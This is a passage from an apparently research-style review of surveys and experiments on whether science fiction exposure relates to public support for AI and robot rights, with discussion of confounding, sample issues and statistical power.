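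The results on animals give Hughes's idea some support. The simple correlation between consuming science fiction and supporting animal rights was only .14, but the association was stronger (β = .25) when he held attitudes to technology and social libertarianism constant. The simple correlation was lower because science fiction consumers tended to be enthusiastic about technology, and people enthusiastic about technology tended to oppose animal rights (r = −.47).

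Hughes also asked which of nine animals researchers should be allowed to use in painful and fatal experiments that clearly benefit humans. The heaviest science fiction consumers distinguished more sharply than the others between fish and dolphins, the two ends of his list. He would expect this if they were judging animals by their minds, but he doesn't report a statistical test of the difference.

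Pauketat and Anthis found no significant association between fan identity and moral expansiveness, a measure of how wide a person's moral circle is (β = .07). The confidence interval runs from a very slight negative association to a β of about .2. Only two of the twelve entities in the measure are machines, so caring more than average about robots alone would barely raise a fan's score.

The donation results are even weaker evidence about science fiction. All the predictors together explained 19 per cent of the variation in how much of their $2 bonus people gave away. The strongest was a diet that restricts animal products, which is unsurprising for a measure dominated by animal charities. Pauketat and Anthis don't include donations among the outcomes that fan identity predicted well. The evidence therefore concerns what fans say, and there is little reason to think it extends to what they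 do with their money.

The surveys also had different results on whether people who care about animals care about machines. In Hughes's sample, support for animal rights and support for machine rights were unrelated (r = −.04). In the 2021 AIMS survey, people who gave animals more moral consideration also tended to give AIs more, and vegans gave AIs more than meat-eaters did. The wording may explain the difference, because animal advocates tend to worry about suffering, and only the AIMS questions describe machines that can suffer.

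### Stories or devices?

In the first AIMS survey, exposure to AI narratives predicted five of six measures of moral consideration, while owning an AI or robotic device predicted none. Pauketat and colleagues suggested that narratives and information about sentient AIs might shape public opinion more than owning the devices does.

Their six measures are a mixed group:

- caution, meaning support for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids
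- support for activism and policies on behalf of sentient AIs
- concern for how people treat sentient AIs
- support for protecting AIs from malicious people
- moral concern for eleven particular kinds of AI, from cleaning robots to digital copies of human brains
- mind perception

Caution is a doubtful measure of moral consideration, because someone might want to ban sentient AI to spare it from suffering or because they fear it. Pauketat and colleagues found that caution did not correlate with the moral consideration of sentient AIs. Mind perception is a belief about machines, not a moral view. The other four measures are plainly moral. Exposure predicted all but one of the six measures, so it predicted at least three of these four.

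The contrast with device ownership is less impressive. The exposure score already counts daily use of AI devices, so ownership may have had little to add. The finding doesn't show that stories matter and devices don't, because it could mean that using devices matters more than owning them.

A later analysis casts further doubt on it. Anthis and colleagues combined the 2021 survey with both 2023 surveys, 3,500 respondents in all, and found that measures of experience with AI, such as reading or watching AI content and owning AI devices, were the strongest predictors of people's attitudes. The 2021 analysis tested ownership alongside demographics and psychological tendencies such as anthropomorphism, whereas Anthis and colleagues describe models that include AI experience and demographics. This difference may explain why ownership mattered in the later analysis but not the earlier one.

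Their analysis is still useful for the question about media because they measure reading and watching material about AI separately from device use, although the measure still includes news. They report that people who often read or watched such material saw more mind in AIs and were more concerned about AI welfare. They describe the analysis as exploratory because they had no hypotheses beforehand, and they say a third factor, such as openness to experience, might explain the association.

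### Expectations, trust and fear

Some of the AIMS results concern attitudes related to robot rights, but not support for those rights. The main surveys asked people to imagine a future in which sentient AI is widespread and to rate, from 1 to 5, how true six statements would be of that future. Pauketat and colleagues found that people with more exposure to AI were more likely to expect AI welfare to be an important social issue (r = .33) and advocacy for AI rights to be necessary (r = .34).

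Respondents who expected AI welfare to become an important political issue did not necessarily want that to happen. Exposure also correlated with expecting people to treat sentient AIs cruelly (.23), exploit them for labour (.20) and use them in research (.27). All six forecasts, both hopeful and grim, rose and fell together across respondents, so some people may simply have chosen higher numbers whatever the question.

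With other factors held constant, exposure had β = .10 for both welfare and advocacy. On the questions' original scale, a person who meets AI daily would score about 0.45 points higher on either forecast than a person who never does. Few respondents came close to daily exposure, and the average score was 1.22 on a scale from 0 to 5. The drop from .34 to .10 is hard to interpret because the model held constant mind perception, anthropomorphism and techno-animism, all of which correlated with exposure. If stories about AI lead people to see minds in machines, and this in turn leads them to expect a movement for AI rights, then controlling for these factors removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

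Fans also trusted AIs more and felt more positive emotions towards them, according to the 2023 supplement, even though much science fiction presents AI as a villain. Pauketat and colleagues also asked whether "Reality matches science fiction". People who agreed saw slightly more risk from AI, as one would expect if they were thinking of killer robots, but agreement was more strongly related to trust and positive emotions. People may have been thinking of helpful robots, or of technologies they had once seen on screen and now used.

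The broader exposure score has little relation to fear. In the pooled AIMS data, it correlated at −.08 with both seeing AI as a threat and supporting bans on technologies such as sentient AI. Both correlations are statistically significant because the sample is large, but exposure shares less than 1 per cent of its variation with either attitude.

Hughes found that science fiction consumers were more enthusiastic about technology, even after he adjusted for gender and sample group (β = .19). They were also more likely to use and enjoy computers (r = .20), but that association disappeared once he adjusted for age and attitudes to technology. Younger people liked computers more and consumed more science fiction.

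### Between 2021 and 2023

The second main AIMS wave covered 1,169 US adults in April and May 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Reported exposure to AI narratives had risen, but support for AI rights had hardly changed. Among people with an opinion, 37.2 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AIs in 2021 and 37.7 per cent did in 2023. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect went from 74.9 to 71.1 per cent, and agreement that they belong in the moral circle went from 48.3 to 44.6 per cent, but neither fall was statistically significant.

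People perceived more mind in AI and felt more moral concern for particular kinds of AI, but they also felt more threatened. Anthis and colleagues found that the share who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7 to 58.7 per cent. Pauketat and colleagues note that media coverage at the time emphasised the dangers of AI, and they suggest that attention to those dangers may reduce concern for its welfare.

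The lack of change in support for robot rights is weak evidence against an effect of exposure. If the association is as small as the regressions on forecasts suggest, a modest rise in exposure would change support too little for a survey of this size to detect. The extra exposure may also have been mostly to news, and a report about job losses is unlikely to affect people the way a film about an android who wants to live does.

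### The associations side by side

The β values below come from models with different controls, so their sizes are not directly comparable. "Positive" means people with more exposure or a stronger fan identity scored higher on the outcome.

| Survey and sample | Exposure measure | Outcome | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes: 278 US environmentalists and medical ethicists, 1992 | Science fiction consumption | Rights for a thinking computer | r = .41, β = .30 |
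| Same | Same | Animal rights | r = .14, β = .25 |
| Same | Same | Abortion rights | r = .04, not significant |
| Same | Same | Favouring physical over cognitive disability | r = −.06, not significant |
| Pauketat and Anthis: 283 US Prolific users, published 2022 | Sci-fi fan identity | Mind in future AIs | β = .30 |
| Same | Same | Leaving AIs out of fairness | β = −.36 |
| Same | Same | Moral expansiveness | β = .07, not significant |
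| AIMS 2021: 1,232 US adults | Exposure to AI narratives, including device use | Six measures of moral consideration | Predicted five |
| AIMS 2021 and 2023 main waves: 2,401 US adults | Same | Mind in current AIs | r = .40 |
| Same | Same | Expecting AI rights advocacy to be necessary (a forecast) | r = .34, β = .10 |
| AIMS 2023 supplement: 1,099 US adults | Sci-fi fan identity, one item | Bill of rights for sentient AIs | Positive |
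| Same | Same | Concern for the treatment of AIs | Positive |
| All three AIMS surveys: 3,500 US adults | Reading or watching AI content | Mind perception and concern for AI welfare | Positive |

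## What the correlations can and cannot show

In all three surveys that measured science fiction separately, fans and heavy consumers were more supportive of machines. The researchers questioned each person only once, so the results show that interest in science fiction and support for machines occur together, but not which came first. Judging whether science fiction had any effect therefore requires considering how well other explanations fit the results.

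### Choosing stories that suit one's views

Hughes wrote that people with certain views "would be attracted to the SF genre", and he did not set out to show that science fiction changes minds. He called the relationship between the genre and those views an "elective affinity", a sociological term for two things that draw each other in. If he was right, the correlation would appear even if no reader changed their mind.

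This is fairly plausible for one of his two science fiction questions, which was about *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. The programme had been on television for only five years when he ran the survey, and his average respondent was 42. Many respondents had probably settled their views on minds and rights before the first episode, and some may have liked the programme because it suited those views. The argument is weaker for novels and films, which respondents could have enjoyed since childhood.

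Self-selection is also a problem for *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, an exploratory study of 287 people, some recruited at the London Secret Cinema during a week in June 2010 and others online that November and December. Participants completed a questionnaire about negative attitudes towards robots and reported which of 12 robot films they had seen. Half of the films portrayed robots positively and half negatively. Participants who had seen more of the films had more positive attitudes. The researchers wrote that viewing *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL-E* "contributes to" such attitudes, but people who already like robots have more reason to see films with lovable robots.

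Self-selection in its narrowest form, though, is hard to believe. People would have to choose science fiction because they already favoured rights for machines, and in 1992 few people can have had a view on the subject before they met it in fiction. They more likely chose the genre for a related reason, such as liking technology, that also influenced their answer about computers. That would be confounding, and Hughes published enough figures to check for some of it.

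### Age, technology and social liberalism

Age is an obvious confounder. Hughes's heaviest consumers of science fiction were on average ten years younger than those who consumed none. Younger people were also more supportive of AIs in Pauketat and Anthis's survey. The 81 participants aged 18 to 25 averaged 2.68 out of 5 for policy support, and the 22 aged 58 or over averaged 1.81. But both surveys' main results come from models that include age, so age alone doesn't explain them.

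Enthusiasm for technology is a more interesting case because it correlated with both sides of Hughes's main result. Science fiction consumption correlated at .41 with support for machine rights and at .26 with enthusiasm for technology. Support for machine rights and enthusiasm for technology correlated at .30. A partial correlation estimates how closely science fiction and machine rights would be related among people with the same attitude to technology:

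(.41 − .26 × .30) / √((1 − .26²)(1 − .30²)) = .332 / .921 ≈ .36

If technology were the only thing connecting science fiction and machine rights, we would expect a correlation of about .08 between them (.26 × .30). The formula subtracts this from the observed .41 and then rescales the result, because each variable varies less once technology is held constant.

The same calculation works for social libertarianism, which correlated at .18 with science fiction and .28 with machine rights. It also works for both attitudes together, using the correlation of .15 between them.

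| Held constant | Science fiction and machine rights |
|---|---|
| Nothing | .41 |
| Social libertarianism | .38 |
| Enthusiasm for technology | .36 |
| Both | .34 |

Most of the association survives. Hughes's own model, which also included age, gave a β of .30.

These adjustments are probably a little too small, because Hughes measured attitudes to technology with only three questions, and the answers did not agree closely (Cronbach's alpha .60). Controlling for a rough measure removes only part of the confounding. If we treat .60 as the scale's reliability and correct for it, the correlations with attitudes to technology rise to about .34 and .39, and the partial correlation falls from .36 to .32.

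There may also be a confounder that Hughes didn't measure. To account for the whole correlation, its correlations with science fiction and with machine rights would have to multiply to .41. If the two were equal, each would be about .64. The largest correlation between two scales in Hughes's published table is .58, between social libertarianism and support for abortion rights, and his two science fiction questions correlate at .60. A single trait is unlikely to be so closely related to both science fiction and machine rights.

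Several weaker confounders could together account for the correlation of .41, however. Five traits unrelated to one another would each need to correlate at only about .29 with both variables. Enthusiasm for technology comes close, with correlations of .26 and .30. Four more traits of that strength that didn't overlap would be surprising, but Hughes didn't measure some possible confounders, such as curiosity and openness to new experiences. The .41 is also an estimate. If the true correlation were .30, near the bottom of the confidence interval, a single confounder would need to correlate at about .55 with both variables.

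Science fiction consumers were no more supportive of abortion rights than other people, which is some evidence against a very general confounder, such as greater tolerance or liberalism. But an interest specific to intelligent machines would fit the whole pattern, and Hughes didn't measure that.

Controlling for attitudes to technology may also remove part of fiction's effect, if science fiction makes people enthusiastic about technology and that enthusiasm makes them more willing to give a computer rights. In that case .36 would be too low. If people were already enthusiastic and that led them to the genre, the adjustment is right. Controlling for age doesn't create this problem, because science fiction can't change a person's age.

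### Openness and techno-animism among fans

Openness to experience, a personality trait that includes broad-mindedness and unconventionality, could lead people both to science fiction and to unusual moral views. Pauketat and Anthis measured it, along with affinity for technology and techno-animism.

Their result for fan identity (β = −.36 for leaving AIs out of considerations of fairness) comes from step 3 of their model. It therefore does not control for openness and techno-animism, which they added at step 4, or for affinity for technology, which they added at step 5.

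The coefficients of the later predictors still give some idea of how much controlling for them would change the −.36. How much adding a predictor changes the coefficient for fan identity depends on how strongly that predictor is related to the outcome with fan identity held constant, and on how closely it is related to fan identity. If either relationship is near zero, the coefficient hardly changes.

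| Predictor | Step | β for leaving AIs out of fairness | β for mind in future AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sci-fi fan identity | 3 | −.36 | .30 |
| Openness to experience | 4 | .04 | .01 |
| Techno-animism | 4 | −.38 | .28 |
| Affinity for technology | 5 | −.04 | −.02 |

Openness and affinity for technology had almost no relation to either outcome when they were added to the model. Even if fans were far more open than other people, controlling for openness could shift the −.36 by only a few hundredths. This is the best available evidence against openness as the explanation, but it isn't very strong. Pauketat and Anthis measured openness with two questions whose answers correlated at only .39, and they added it to the model at the same time as related traits such as global citizenship, which may have absorbed some of its influence.

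Techno-animism is the variable most likely to explain part of the association. The published tables don't give its correlation with fan identity, so the 0.3 in this example is invented. If people one standard deviation higher in fan identity were also 0.3 standard deviations higher in techno-animism, controlling for techno-animism would shrink the coefficient for fan identity by .38 × .3, or about .11, from −.36 to about −.25.

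Like enthusiasm for technology, though, techno-animism could be part of fiction's effect, if stories about robots lead people to think that machines have spirits.

### Influence in both directions

Hughes thought that science fiction and attitudes probably influenced each other. In his diagram of the results, he treated only age and gender as causes, because science fiction consumption, many of the attitudes and even membership of his two sample groups were "probably mutually causative". For example, a teenager who likes computers might read Isaac Asimov, pick up the idea that a robot could be a citizen, and then look for more books like that. Hughes's survey can't show how much each influence contributed to the correlation of .41, because different mixtures of the two could produce the same figure.

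Researchers have found evidence of such a loop for a different attitude, identification with all humanity. *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Fuzhong Wu and Zheng Zhang surveyed 543 Chinese college students three times over two months. Each time, the students reported how much science fiction they had recently engaged with, how often they felt awe and how strongly they identified with all humanity. Engagement with science fiction predicted increases in awe, which predicted increases in identification with humanity. Students who already identified strongly with humanity also tended to seek out more science fiction the following month.

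The second finding is direct evidence of self-selection, and it came from the same students as the evidence of influence. But someone who feels close to all human beings may not care about machines, and could even treat them as outsiders.

### How the questions may create or hide a link

Pauketat and Anthis asked their survey participants how glad they were to be science fiction fans before asking any questions about what AIs deserve. People who have just described themselves as fans may then answer as they think a fan should. Pauketat and colleagues deliberately avoided this in the 2023 AIMS supplement by asking about AI first, but people who have just defended the welfare of robots may then feel more like science fiction fans.

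Both surveys found a positive association, so question order could fully explain it only if asking about either topic first created a positive association, which is possible but not very likely. The order could still have made the association look stronger. To measure this, researchers could ask half the participants about science fiction first and the other half about AI first, and compare the two correlations.

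Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In Pauketat and Anthis's survey, agreeing with "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan" raised a person's fan score, and agreeing that fairness applies to artificial beings counted as support for AIs. People who agree with everything would therefore score as fans who support AIs. Pauketat and colleagues mention this tendency as a possible reason for the high level of moral concern in the 2021 AIMS survey. The tendency is less of a problem for Hughes's main result because his science fiction questions asked what people read and watched, not whether they agreed with a statement.

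All these surveys rely on what people say they watch. If people's reporting errors are random, the measured correlation will be weaker than the true one. But people who are fond of robots may remember robot films better than people who find robots dull, and this would make the measured correlation stronger.

Hughes measured attitudes to machine rights with a single question. One answer contains a lot of chance variation, which lowers correlations, so the link with science fiction in this sample may have been stronger than .41. The wording may also have made science fiction consumers more likely to agree. Hughes asked about a harmless computer that thinks like a human being, and a *Star Trek* viewer could picture the android Data straight away. Others may have disagreed because they couldn't imagine one. Science fiction might then have affected the answer by making the scenario familiar, without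 changing anyone's moral principles.

The AIMS item on exposure has a different weakness, because it combines stories with news and other material. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked a national US sample about technology news and science fiction viewing separately. People who followed technology news more closely became more supportive of AI over the next six months, but science fiction viewing had no such overall link. The study measured support for AI, not for AI rights, but if news and fiction also relate differently to support for AI rights, the AIMS item can't show it.

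Results can depend on how researchers measure engagement with science fiction. Brewer and Cuddy's *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* used the 2024 national survey of 1,015 US adults and found that viewing science fiction was associated with support for mind uploading, while absorption in it was associated with support for making other planets habitable. A survey that asked only about viewing could have missed the second link.

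### Who answered

Hughes's respondents were activists and ethicists, and the environmentalists among them were less enthusiastic about technology than the others (β = −.29). Because his sample included many technology sceptics, it may have covered a wider range of attitudes to technology than a national survey would. A wider range tends to produce larger correlations, so these attitudes might be a weaker confounder among the general public than in his sample.

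Another problem is that Pauketat and Anthis recruited through Prolific, whose participants may differ from the general public in their attitudes to AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared AIMS survey responses collected in November and December 2024 from 1,099 US adults recruited to match the national population and 1,510 recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. The two groups' responses differed by a statistically significant amount on 82 per cent of the items.

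| Measure, 2024 | National sample | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or watching material about AI (0 to 5) | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Mind perception, current AIs (0 to 100) | 45.61 | 40.62 |
| Moral concern for particular kinds of AI | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Concern for the treatment of sentient AIs (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| Believes sentient AIs already exist | 17% | 11% |

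The Prolific group read and watched more material about AI but saw less mind in AIs and felt less moral concern for them. Among individuals, however, more exposure goes with more concern. Both can be true if something else about Prolific users lowers their concern by more than their exposure raises it.

Pauketat and colleagues tried to explain the gap in moral concern, but differences in age, sex, income, politics, exposure to and experience with AI, and other characteristics accounted for only 4.3 per cent of it. This suggests that adjusting for demographics may do little to correct a Prolific sample, and that a standard list of control variables can leave out a lot.

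The comparison concerns average levels, and Pauketat and colleagues didn't report whether the association with science fiction differed between the two groups. A sample's correlation can be accurate even when its average is not. The 2023 supplement, which did not use Prolific, found a positive association between fan identity and concern for AIs, so the direction of the association is probably not peculiar to Prolific users, though its size might be.

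### Following the same people

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people more than once. If they measure both science fiction viewing and attitudes each time, they can test whether watching more science fiction predicts greater support later, after accounting for earlier attitudes, and whether supportive people later watch more. Wu and Zhang did this for identification with humanity, but neither they nor Brewer and colleagues measured support for robot rights.

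Brewer and colleagues came closest in subject. They interviewed 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again in September and October. They measured support for AI on a five-point scale that combined support for developing it, support for publicly funding research on it and opposition to banning it. With people's first answers and other factors held constant, each step up the science fiction viewing scale was associated with a change of only 0.02 points in support (standard error 0.03). The predicted difference between someone who rarely watched the genre and someone who watched it nearly every day was 0.06 points, with a confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.24. The result rules out a large average effect over six months, but not a small one.

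An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted support of 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among regular science fiction viewers, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology and 2.65 for those who never did. These combinations raised the share of variation the model explained by less than one percentage point, so other researchers should replicate the finding before anyone relies on it.

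Brewer and colleagues measured science fiction viewing only in the first interview, so they couldn't test whether attitudes to AI led people to watch more or less of it. A panel study of robot rights would need to ask about both viewing and attitudes in each interview. With three or more interviews, researchers could also compare each person with their own average. If someone's support rises after months in which they watched more than usual, a stable trait such as openness can't explain the rise, even if nobody measured that trait.

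Even in a study that followed the same people over time, changes in their lives could explain a link between viewing and attitudes. Someone who takes a job at a robotics company may start watching films about androids and also start to care about robots. A six-month panel would also miss any effect that happened before it began. A woman of 45 who read Asimov at 14, for example, may have changed her mind thirty years before the first interview. Researchers would also need about 3,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .05 between viewing and later change in attitudes.

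### Before and after a film

The release of a popular film could serve as a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control exposes some people and not others. Suppose researchers survey the same people in the month before a film about a sympathetic android opens and again a month later. Suppose also that support for robot rights, on a seven-point scale, rises from 3.4 to 3.7 among those who saw the film and from 2.9 to 3.0 among those who didn't. The viewers were already more supportive before the film, as self-selection would produce, but their support also rose by 0.2 points more than the others' did.

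That extra 0.2 is evidence of an effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Filmgoers who are keen on technology might have been growing more supportive anyway. Several surveys before the release would show whether the groups had been changing at the same rate.

Researchers could avoid the problem that people choose which films they see by comparing countries where a film is released at different times. If it opened in Britain in March and in Ireland in June, they could compare people in the two countries in May, whether or not they had seen it. But most people don't see any particular film. If 10 per cent of British adults saw this one and their support rose by 0.2 standard deviations, the national average would rise by only 0.02. A simple comparison would need about 39,000 people in each country to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that. Interviewing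 the same people before and after the release might halve the number, but that would still be far more people than any survey of robot rights has questioned.

Trailers, interviews and newspaper articles about whether robots could feel also accompany films, so a rise in support might come from the publicity. Other events can happen at the same time. ChatGPT, for example, was released between the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys. To isolate the effect of the story, researchers have to choose who sees it.

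## Experiments that show people science fiction

Few researchers have randomly assigned people to watch science fiction, and even fewer have then asked them how people should treat machines. Andrew Brandt came closest to doing both in *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, an undated report that cites a survey from 2021.

### A digital copy learns to obey

Brandt used scenes from "White Christmas", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. They follow a digital copy of a person's mind, which has to work as that person's household assistant. Brandt divided the scenes into three parts:

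- learning (4½ minutes), in which the copy discovers that it is a copy and now lives in a smart home system
- training (5½ minutes), in which it goes through days and then weeks of sensory deprivation to make it obey
- serving (just over 2 minutes), in which it runs the house and manages its owner's schedule

Brandt randomly assigned US college students to watch the first part of a video, the first two parts or all three. His results cover 102 of them, aged 18 to 25. After the video, they rated three statements about "True AI", his term for sentient AI, from 1 to 6. The statements were that humanity will be better off with it, that it deserves not to be treated cruelly and that humans should be able to own it. The students also estimated the chance that True AI will ever exist. Finally, they rated their sympathy for the AI in the video and their concern for its welfare, each from 1 to 4.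 Brandt averaged the two ratings to measure empathic concern.

Empathic concern differed between the groups (F(2,98) = 4.38, p = .015). F compares the differences between groups with the differences within them, and is usually around 1 if the video has no effect. Brandt had asked the students beforehand whether other people's misfortunes concerned them. With their answers held constant, the version they watched accounted for about 8 per cent of the remaining variation in concern. Students who saw all three parts felt more concern than those who saw only the first (p = .020 after correction for multiple comparisons).

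The groups did not differ in their general views (p = .796) or in their estimates of whether sentient AI will exist (p = .823). Across all groups, the average rating was 4.50 for the statement against cruelty, 3.10 for ownership and 3.02 for benefit to humanity, on a scale with a midpoint of 3.5.

Every group saw some of the episode, so Brandt's experiment tests whether seeing more of the story has a further effect, not whether the story has an effect at all. If the first part had already persuaded students to oppose cruelty to sentient AI, all three groups would have changed together and Brandt would have found no difference between them. His result therefore does not show that fiction makes people care about one fictional machine without changing their views of machines in general.

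Students who saw all three parts spent nearly three times as long with the character as those who saw only the first, and they also saw it suffer and work. Time alone may matter. In *Feeling Sorry for Someone?* (Kanero and Azmat, 2026), 184 people listened to short or long podcast episodes with AI hosts, and those who heard the longer episodes attributed more experience to the hosts, especially if they were empathic. To separate the effect of time from that of suffering, Brandt could have added a group that watched 12 minutes in which the owner treats the copy well.

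Dropouts are another problem. Brandt started with 169 participants and removed 67 of them, or 40 per cent, because their answers were incomplete. Randomly assigned groups stay comparable only if similar people drop out of each. Suppose 56 students start the longest version, and half would rate their concern for the copy at 3 out of 4 and half at 2, for an average of 2.5. If 20 of the less concerned students get bored and close the survey, the average rises to 2.78, although the video hasn't changed anyone's feelings. Brandt doesn't report how many people each group lost or when they left. If most of them left before the video started, the dropouts probably didn't bias the comparison.

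### How small a difference could the experiment detect?

With 102 students in three groups, Brandt had about 34 per group. The smallest difference a comparison of two groups can reliably detect follows from three facts:

1. If each group has n people, chance alone makes the difference between their averages vary with a standard error of √(2/n), measured in standard deviations of the outcome. For 34 people this is √(2/34), or about 0.243.
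2. To be significant at the .05 level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors.
3. For an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, making 2.80 in total.

Brandt's smallest reliably detectable difference was therefore about 2.80 × 0.243 = 0.68 standard deviations. Rearranging the formula gives the number needed per group for a difference of d standard deviations:

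n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| True difference (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) report in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* that 200 people per group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28, and the formula gives the same answer.

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is a realistic target. When Pauketat and colleagues described the fictional assistant Corion as sentient, moral consideration rose by only about 0.25 standard deviations. With 34 people per group, a researcher has about a 13 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2. An experiment with three groups would need 1,179 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, or about 1,950 recruits if it lost participants at the same rate as Brandt's did.

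A difference of 0.68 standard deviations on the statement about cruelty would be about 0.8 points on the six-point scale. If the longest version had raised agreement from 4.4 to 4.6, Brandt would most likely have missed it. These figures are only a guide to his combined result, because he tested his three general statements together.

The small groups also make the result for empathic concern less certain. With 34 people per group, an observed difference below about 0.48 standard deviations can't be significant, so a study this small that finds a significant difference will often have overestimated it. If Brandt's groups were equal in size, his p-value of .020 implies a difference of nearly 0.7 standard deviations between the shortest and longest versions, and the true difference may well be smaller.

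### Sympathy for one machine

Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) used a similar story in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*. They asked 273 US adults to read an article set in an imagined future about an emulation, a software model of a human brain. The emulation works in a factory under unpleasant conditions, suffers psychologically and is shut down as obsolete. The researchers randomly assigned readers to imagine how the emulation felt, to stay objective, or to receive no instructions.

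| Average, from 1 to 7 | Imagine its feelings | No instructions | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Prejudice against artificial beings | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 |

Readers who imagined the emulation's feelings had more sympathy for it than those who tried to stay objective. But the three groups did not differ significantly in moral concern for emulations (p = .908) or in prejudice against artificial beings in general (p = .575).

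Across individuals, empathic concern and moral concern correlated at .61, so researchers relying on a survey might well have expected that raising one would raise the other. Ladak and colleagues suggest that staying objective may increase moral concern in some other way, which would cancel out the advantage of sympathy. Everyone read the same article, so the experiment tested the effect of the instructions, not the effect of the story. Readers rated the article's believability at 2.51 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for a similar article about a farmed pig.

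Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, found a similar split without using fiction. In an April 2023 experiment with 220 participants, they compared people who had a short chatbot conversation to people who did not. The conversation affected feelings about the chatbot but not about AI more broadly.

These experiments make Brandt's pattern more plausible. But they don't show whether fiction about a suffering machine changes general moral views, because none of them compares people who saw such a story with people who saw a different one.

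### A full-length robot film

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, did use a control film. The experiment probably took place around summer 2014, when they checked the films' online ratings. They recruited 65 people from introductory social science classes and randomly assigned them to one of two films. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends his service robot. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the control, is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. The researchers excluded nine people who missed the second questionnaire or already knew of one of the films, which left 29 in the robot group and 27 in the control group.

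They measured three outcomes on five-point scales, first straight after the film and again about 16 days later:

- how clear an idea people had of humanoid robots that assist the elderly
- how well such robots fitted with people's principles and sense of themselves
- how willing they were to use one

The robot film made people's ideas clearer by 1.00 point immediately and by 0.97 points at the second measurement (p < .001 both times). These increases are less impressive than they sound, because one item asked whether people could name chores a robot might do for an elderly person, and they had just watched a robot help one for an hour and a half.

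The film had no significant overall effect on willingness to use a robot, with a difference of 0.16 points at first (p = .54) and 0.12 later (p = .65). Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect of 0.30 (95 per cent confidence interval .07 to .70), which is the product of three estimates. The film made people's ideas 1.00 point clearer, each extra point of clarity was associated with 0.38 points more on fit, and each extra point of fit was associated with 0.79 points more willingness.

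Random assignment directly tests only the first step in that chain. The other two are correlations between answers, so they have the same problems as the surveys. For example, people who already liked robots may have paid closer attention to the film and also been more willing to use a robot. If the chain is real, something else about the film must have put people off, because the overall effect was smaller than 0.30. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a robot can also make it less appealing.

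The groups had 29 and 27 participants, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.75 standard deviations. Participants watched in sessions of 5 to 18 people, and those in the same room may have influenced one another's reactions. The analysis treats their responses as independent, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are.

None of the three outcomes concerned moral status. Willingness to use a robot isn't a good substitute for a measure of moral status, because someone who comes to see a robot as a person may be less comfortable using it as a servant.

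Two other experiments measured opinions about policy towards a technology rather than what people owe to it. An article on Good Authority, a political science website, describes one on whether science fiction influences opinion about banning autonomous weapons. In the other, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested how wording and images affect support for developing, funding and banning AI.

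Games are worth testing because players can make choices on a machine's behalf. *How decisive are you while playing a video game?* (2025) argues that *Detroit: Become Human*, a game about androids who rebel against oppression, steers players towards predetermined outcomes. The paper is an interpretation of the game and does not measure whether players' attitudes change. An experiment could test whether making the choices affects attitudes by having some participants play as the androids and others watch a recording of the same scenes.

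### Changing minds with facts

Researchers have tested factual arguments on far more people. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 US users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to rate eleven possible rights for future AIs and robots from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). At first, participants on average supported only protection from cruelty. They then spent an average of about 98 seconds reading one of four randomly assigned sets of six to nine cards, and rated the rights again.

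| What the cards explained | People | Standardised change |
|---|---|---|
| Some non-humans, such as a river in New Zealand, already have legal rights | 306 | 0.44 |
| Legal personhood isn't only for humans | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about what legal personhood requires | 286 | 0.14 |
| Women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other people | 382 | 0.13 |

Support rose after all four sets. The cards about non-humans raised it most, by 0.41 points on the original scale. But average support for the ten other rights remained negative. About 17 per cent of the participants who were opposed overall at first became supportive overall.

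The experiment had no group without cards, so some of the increase may have come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the researchers wanted. Because all four groups answered twice, the best evidence is the difference between them. Support rose 0.28 points more after the cards about non-humans than after the cards about humans, which suggests that the content mattered.

The cards about non-humans had their largest effects on support for the rights to enter contracts, to sue and be sued, and to hold assets. They did not significantly increase support for protection from cruelty. Lima and colleagues suggest that support for this right was already positive, leaving less room for change. It may also be that knowing a river's legal status doesn't help people judge whether a robot can suffer. If so, facts about the law and stories about suffering machines may affect support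 for different rights.

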